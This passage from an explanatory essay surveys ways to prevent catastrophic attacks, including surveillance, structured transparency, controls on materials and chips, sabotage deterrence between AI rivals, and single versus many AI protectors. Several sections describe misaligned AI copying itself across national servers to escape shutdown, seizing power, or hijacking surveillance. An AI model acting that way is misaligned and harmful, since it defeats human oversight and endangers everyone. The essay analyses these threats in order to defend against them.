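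Using the same monitor design everywhere would spread any flaw to every settlement, but it would also make it more likely that no settlement has one. If each of 100 billion settlements designed its own monitor, with a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, about a billion would have a flawed one. If they all used one design with the same chance of a flaw, there would be a 99 per cent chance that none did, and people could spend a long time reducing the risk before the first ship left. Stone also proposes sending the same AI systems to every star, with updates from a central source, and admits that the source would be a single point of failure. Monitors under one authority would also amount to a single controller, with all the dangers of that.

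Ord suggests a gentler alternative of making most settlements incapable of destroying anyone else. Some could have only robots, while others might have people living with simple technology or inside virtual worlds from which they can't affect anything outside. This would still require something to keep the settlements that way for billions of years.

Humanity would lose little by waiting. Ord calculates that the region within its reach shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, so a delay of a million years would lose only about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies. A delay that made the monitors even slightly more reliable would gain far more than that. But it would be hard to get everyone to wait, and a single group that left early without a monitor could found settlements that nobody else controls. Finnveden thinks interstellar travel is hard enough that very capable AI will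 probably come first and, if people manage to align it, have plenty of time to find solutions. Stone worries that the same AI could speed up shipbuilding more than it speeds up wisdom.

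## Stopping attacks before they begin

Most attacks take far longer to prepare than to carry out. A government needs years to build a nuclear missile that reaches its target in half an hour, and a cult might spend a year making a virus that it releases in an afternoon. Defenders who act during the preparation have more time and far fewer people to deal with. Acting early is also the only defense against something like vacuum decay, which nobody could stop once it started.

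Long preparation also gives defenders many chances to notice an attack. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, such as renting a building or buying an incubator, and defenders independently have a 20 per cent chance of noticing each one. The chance that they notice at least one step is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent. If a superintelligence helps the attackers reduce the plan to three steps, the chance falls to 49 per cent.

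Stopping an attack before it begins is difficult because almost everyone who buys equipment such as an incubator has an innocent use for it, such as biology research or keeping chickens. To pick out a cult planning an attack, defenders must be able to see things that people normally keep private and have the power to stop people who may turn out to be innocent.

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a world with such weapons. People could restrict the technology, change the motives of those who might use it, police individuals before they act, or govern states much more effectively.

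### Restricting technology

Stopping all technological progress would mean ending invention almost everywhere, and Bostrom thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers to give up only a few especially dangerous lines of research. His example is laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium that might make nuclear power slightly cheaper and nuclear bombs much easier to build.

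He also wants to slow dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, a strategy he calls *differential technological development*. Even if every possible technology arrives eventually, the order matters. For example, installing air filters in people's buildings five years before an engineered virus appears, rather than five years after, could save billions of lives.

Secrecy is unlikely to work for long. Bostrom imagines a government that bans nuclear physics because somebody has found an easy way to make a bomb. It can't explain the ban without giving away the secret, so idle physicists try to guess it. Some work it out, and a few of them share it with colleagues to impress them. Meanwhile, scientists abroad discover it independently.

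Aligned superintelligences could help by predicting which research would lead to weapons before anyone does it, and by offering scientists a safer way to develop the same medicines that research would have produced. They would need to know what laboratories and AI developers were working on, and to control the funding, equipment or computing power that the dangerous work required. But if they refused to help with one obscure area of chemistry, a cult seeking a weapon would know where to look. They could hide that area by refusing to help across a much larger one, but this would also block a lot of useful research.

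Nielsen points out that neither Bostrom nor Buterin has solved the incentive problem. Everybody benefits from safety, including people who don't pay for it, so markets supply too little of it. He suggests taxing AI companies for the harm they cause, perhaps with an "AI danger tax" similar to a carbon tax. Such a tax could work for harms that happen often enough to measure, but it is hard to see how to set the rate for a disaster that has never happened.

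### Changing people's motives

Bostrom doesn't expect much from changing the motives of lone attackers, since even one who still wants to attack may be enough to cause a catastrophe. He is more hopeful about screening people while a weapon is new and only the staff of a certain kind of laboratory can make it, because employers then have few people to screen. Changing motives could also help with governments. If two nuclear powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do, neither would worry much about a surprise attack.

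An aligned superintelligence could talk patiently with people who were drifting towards violence, and might persuade many of them to stop. To reach them all, it would have to know who they were or talk to everyone. A system that adjusted eight billion minds until nobody wanted to attack would be doing to them what Christiano feared an attacker would do to Paul.

Changing motives is more realistic for machines than for people, because developers choose how to train an AI system and can correct every copy they control. Kokotajlo thinks the world can perhaps tolerate some misaligned AI systems, as long as the most powerful ones are always aligned. That is plausible for attacks the powerful systems can stop, but a weaker misaligned system could still help a cult make a virus that nobody can stop.

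### Watching everybody

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very effective policing might require. Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software watches the wearer's hands and surroundings and alerts a human officer if it detects anything suspicious. The officer can question the wearer through the tag or send a drone. Watching eight billion people at $140 each per year would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, roughly 1 per cent of world output. Bostrom thinks the fall in ordinary crime might save more than that.

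A system that identifies attackers in advance would also have to be extremely accurate. Suppose that one person in a million would attack if they could, which is 8,000 people worldwide, and that the system catches 99.9 per cent of them but also wrongly accuses one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag 7,992 potential attackers along with about 8 million innocent people, and it would miss eight attackers. The system would fail if any one of those eight could release a virus that kills everyone.

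Superintelligent analysis could make this much more accurate. If the system flagged only one innocent person in a million, about half of the people it flagged would be guilty. But to have a 99 per cent chance of stopping all 8,000 attackers, it could miss only about one attacker in 800,000. Nobody knows whether that is possible, especially if the attackers have superintelligent advice about how to behave on camera.

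Such a system would take years to build, and Bostrom warns that a new weapon might come with only days or hours of notice. He considers building the system early and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits that this would make oppression more likely, since a bad government would only have to switch it on. The system would also do little about dangerous governments. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments with enough control over their own people to tax them, conscript them and fill them with propaganda.

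### Seeing only what safety requires

Drexler (2024), in *Security without dystopia*, argues that *structured transparency* could protect people without total surveillance. These systems let an inspector learn a few agreed facts and nothing else. In the virus case, software could check every DNA order while keeping the orders encrypted. It would alert the police and reveal the customer's name only if it found a dangerous sequence, and it would reject any question not on the agreed list, such as which customers belong to a political party.

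Limits on the number of questions also matter. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of people who fit a description, so 33 well-chosen questions are enough to single out one person among eight billion. An official who could ask unlimited harmless-looking questions would soon know almost as much as one who could read the files.

Governments could use similar methods on each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that an AI inspector could read the code in a rival's data centre and report only whether the project was breaking an agreement. A human inspector would remember some of the secrets. An aligned superintelligence would be well suited to the job if both governments trusted it and could check that the other side hadn't tampered with it.

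This is probably the best answer to the fear that prevention requires a police state, though it is far from finished. Drexler expects problems with reliability, computing costs and trust. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), which credits him with the name, says its tools are not complete solutions. Inspection doesn't help with a laboratory that the inspectors don't know about, so somebody still has to look for hidden ones. Whoever runs the system could also secretly change the list of questions, unless outsiders can verify what the software does.

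### Watching materials instead of people

Defenders don't need to watch everyone if the weapon requires something scarce. Nuclear weapons are the best example. Nobody has used one in war since 1945. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975, but only nine have them today, and no terrorist group is known to have had one.

The hard part of building a nuclear bomb is getting the plutonium or enriched uranium, which usually takes large, expensive plants that other countries can often detect. Lack of knowledge isn't the obstacle. According to Ted Taylor, a crude bomb needs only about a dozen kilograms of plutonium oxide, some high explosive and a few things from a hardware store. Energy isn't the obstacle either, since Nielsen calculates that the energy released by a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity.

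Nuclear controls have not always worked. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The world also has over 500 tonnes of separated plutonium, so a thief could take a dozen kilograms, about one part in 40,000, without leaving an obvious gap. And the number of nuclear states is low partly because many countries that could build a bomb rely on American protection instead. Still, controls on materials have almost certainly done more to keep bombs away from terrorists than any attempt to watch potential bombers.

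| Scarce input | Why defenders can control it | How attackers might get round the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | Production needs large plants, and a bomb needs kilograms | Theft, or an easier way to enrich uranium |
| Made-to-order DNA | Most buyers use specialised suppliers | Desktop machines, or a stolen virus sample |
| Advanced AI chips | Very few companies can make them | Smuggling, a stolen model, or software that needs fewer chips |

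Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should supply DNA, instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat AI chips rather like uranium. Officials would track the chips, chips would confirm their location, and owners would have to prove that they had scrapped old ones.

Controls on chips will probably weaken faster than controls on uranium. Suppose that training a dangerous AI system takes 100,000 chips today, and that better methods cut that number by two-thirds every year. After five years, training would take about 400 chips, which would fit in an ordinary office. Running a stolen system would take even fewer. But no improvement in bomb design would make it physically possible to build a nuclear weapon from a few grams of plutonium.

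Watching a few thousand factories and laboratories takes far fewer resources than watching eight billion people, and is harder to turn into tyranny. A superintelligence could track every kilogram of material and every chip. But this control fails if a weapon needs only common things, like the battery, metal and glass in Bostrom's imaginary bomb, and a superintelligent attacker would look for that kind of weapon.

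### Getting every country to take part

The virus could escape if even one country refused to control its laboratories. If each of 195 countries had a 99 per cent chance of setting up reliable controls, independently of the others, the chance that all of them did would be only 14 per cent. Bostrom compares a country that refuses, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

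His solution is global governance strong enough to make every state comply. It could order every country to give up its nuclear weapons, then inspect each country as intrusively as necessary. It might keep some nuclear weapons itself, in case anyone secretly rebuilt theirs.

History gives little reason to expect this soon. According to Bostrom, getting rid of most nuclear weapons during the Cold War could have saved over $10 trillion and made everyone safer, but the two sides couldn't agree to do it. Aligned superintelligences could find better bargains and explain to each government what it stood to lose. They could also check that governments kept those bargains, if the governments let them into military bases. But binding a nuclear-armed state to an agreement requires either its consent or a safe way to coerce it, and brilliant negotiators wouldn't necessarily make either easy.

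Kokotajlo favours international control of advanced AI. He says this is "one hegemon" only in the sense that the UN Security Council is, and thinks it could work even if attack generally beats defence. Noah Weinberger pointed out in a comment that the United States and China can each veto any Security Council proposal. A new body might have different rules, but both countries would have to agree to give up the veto.

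In a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson objected to Bostrom's whole approach. Bostrom had written that he would say almost nothing about the downsides of surveillance and global government because people already understood them. Hanson replied that anyone who looks for new benefits of stronger government should look equally hard for new dangers. He also worried that "bad cases make bad law", since policies designed for very unlikely disasters may work badly in ordinary life. He added that extreme stories about too much government are just as easy to invent.

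Hanson also doubted that small groups are becoming more destructive, and said he hadn't seen data showing such a trend. He cited the futurist Anders Sandberg, who had compared weapons by theoretical lethality per dollar and found nuclear bombs roughly level with the AK-47 rifle. A commenter replied that someone who steals a bomb doesn't pay the cost of building it.

The missing trend is a good reason not to build the Panopticon today. It is weaker evidence about a world with superintelligence, because the danger there comes from help that no small group has ever had. But superintelligence makes Hanson's point about unknown dangers of government more important. Past tyrannies depended on soldiers and clerks who could refuse orders, and a government with obedient machines wouldn't need them.

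### Deterrence and mutual sabotage

Defenders can also try to prevent an attack by threatening to punish it. In a simple model, a threat works if

pC > B

where p is the chance that the defenders identify and punish the attacker, C is how much the attacker would mind the punishment, and B is what the attacker expects to gain. Nuclear deterrence works fairly well because missiles usually show where they came from, and governments would mind very much if they lost their cities.

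The threat of punishment barely deters an attacker who accepts death. Japan had the death penalty in 1995, and it didn't stop Aum Shinrikyo from releasing sarin in the Tokyo subway. Even a terrible punishment barely deters an attacker whom the defenders can't identify, and they probably couldn't identify who released a virus that spread unnoticed for weeks. Scientists still disagree about how Covid began, years after it killed millions of people.

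Good defences can discourage some of the people whom threats don't deter. Someone willing to die for a cause may not be willing to die in an attack that will probably fail. A cult might therefore give up on a virus that air filters would probably stop, though it might then choose another weapon.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a kind of deterrence for the AI race. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's project that looks likely to produce a superintelligence, because the state would be in danger whether or not the rival could control it. If every government knows this, none should try to get far ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the situation between the great powers.

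A government might first spy on its rival's developers, then secretly sabotage the AI's training so that the finished system performed poorly. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war, and to put data centres far from cities. They oppose attempts to build bomb-proof data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. The standoff is meant to be temporary, giving governments time to reach inspection agreements.

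The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and governments threaten to retaliate after it happens. To stop a superintelligence from being built, they have to strike first, relying on spies' reports about an unfinished computer program. They may start a war over a harmless project if they strike too early, but if they wait too long, the superintelligence may already exist and may be very good at defending itself.

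They also have to find every project. If there are ten, and spies have a 95 per cent chance of finding each one in time, they have a 40 per cent chance of missing at least one. The odds get worse as training needs fewer chips. Sabotage mostly causes delay, since a developer with good backups can repair the damage and start again. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start the kind of war the policy is meant to avoid.

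This kind of deterrence would also delay aligned superintelligences, because a government that fears its rival's power has nearly as much reason to sabotage an aligned superintelligence as a misaligned one. The delay is useful if people spend it learning how to align AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that such deterrence doesn't help against terrorists, so they would rely on keeping chips and dangerous models out of terrorists' hands.

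### Protectors who obey the law

As Barten and Martin warn, the law would restrict defensive AI systems much more than their attackers. Suppose a misaligned AI breaks into a server in Germany and copies itself to one in Brazil. It can then move on to a third country without anyone's permission. A German security company can clean its client's machine but usually can't touch the Brazilian one. The German police can investigate the crime in Germany but have to ask the Brazilian police for help. The German army or secret service could attack the Brazilian server without asking, but Brazil might reasonably treat that as a hostile act.

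Barten and Martin describe these four legal forms and a fifth, an AI sovereign, which runs a state or closely advises its leader and can do whatever the constitution allows. It would have the fewest limits, and the state's citizens would have the most to lose if it were misaligned.

Police would also have no grounds to stop an AI that gained power legally, entirely by persuading people. If its owner wanted it to take over, nobody could get the owner's consent to switch it off. Barten and Martin add that a powerful AI that broke the law even slightly might cause such a backlash that it would have to seize power to continue.

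This problem is serious, but people can reduce it by changing the law. Many countries already make it a crime to develop a biological weapon, so police who find the cult's laboratory can act before anything is released. Governments could also agree in advance to let a judge in one country order the shutdown of a runaway AI in another within minutes. Powers like these become dangerous themselves if they are too broad, and they are easier to accept if they expire quickly and somebody reviews every use.

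Protectors also gain a great deal by acting legally, as Barten and Martin grant. An aligned superintelligence could openly buy a million chips, ask banks to freeze an account and warn the public on television. A hidden attacker has to steal or lie to get most of these things, and each theft gives someone another chance to notice. If the protectors have 99 times the attacker's resources, it will be largely because people are willing to cooperate with them, and they would lose much of that advantage if they broke the law.

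### One controller or many protectors

A *single controller*, one authority that can stop any rival anywhere, would solve several of these problems. It wouldn't need Brazil's permission, and no country could shelter the cult. But everybody's safety would depend on it. Bostrom warns that a world government captured by a harmful ideology or interest group might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live. A misaligned controller could also kill everyone, since no rival would be able to stop it.

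Whether several protectors would be safer depends on how hard the attack is to stop. Suppose there are ten equally powerful protectors, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being secretly misaligned.

| Arrangement | Disaster happens if | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | It is misaligned | 5% |
| Ten protectors, and a majority can stop any attack | At least five are misaligned | 0.006% |
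| Ten protectors, and nobody can stop an attack | At least one is misaligned | 40% |

Having many protectors is therefore far better than having one if defence works, but far worse if it doesn't. The middle figure is also too optimistic. Abram Demski noted in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post that even hundreds of AI companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. If there is a 3 per cent chance that all ten share the same fatal flaw, the risk is at least 3 per cent.

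Many protectors could also fail without any of them being misaligned. They might race each other and neglect safety, or each assume that another was watching a particular laboratory. Two of them might lose a week disagreeing about whether an outbreak was an attack. But creating a single controller is dangerous too. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that China would sabotage an American attempt to create one rather than let itself be controlled by the winner.

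Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, prefers many protectors, so he wants to "armor the sheep", making potential victims harder to harm, instead of hunting down every attacker. Hunting every attacker requires someone who can see and act everywhere. Any country that tried to do this would frighten its rivals, and a powerful AI could take over the surveillance system and turn it against people. Air filters, by contrast, don't threaten other countries and are of little use to an attacker. Buterin does support a treaty to regulate the most advanced computer hardware, but he insists that it include armed forces because he considers military projects the main source of risk.

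Kokotajlo shares Buterin's fear of a single AI hegemon, but he would decide case by case whether to shield people from attacks or stop the attackers first. He seems to be right. Filters might stop most viruses, but no protection would help against vacuum decay or machines that overheat the planet, so somebody has to stop those attacks before they begin.

People could limit the hunting to a few things, such as plutonium, mirror organisms and very large AI projects, and leave everything else to many separate protectors. They could also require several protectors to agree before any of them used force. If seven of the ten in the table had to agree, the chance that misaligned systems could order an attack by themselves would be about one in 12 million. The chance that four or more were misaligned, and so could block a necessary attack, would be about 0.1 per cent. The superintelligences might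 vote within seconds, but if each had to consult its own government first, the cult could reach the airport before the vote was complete.
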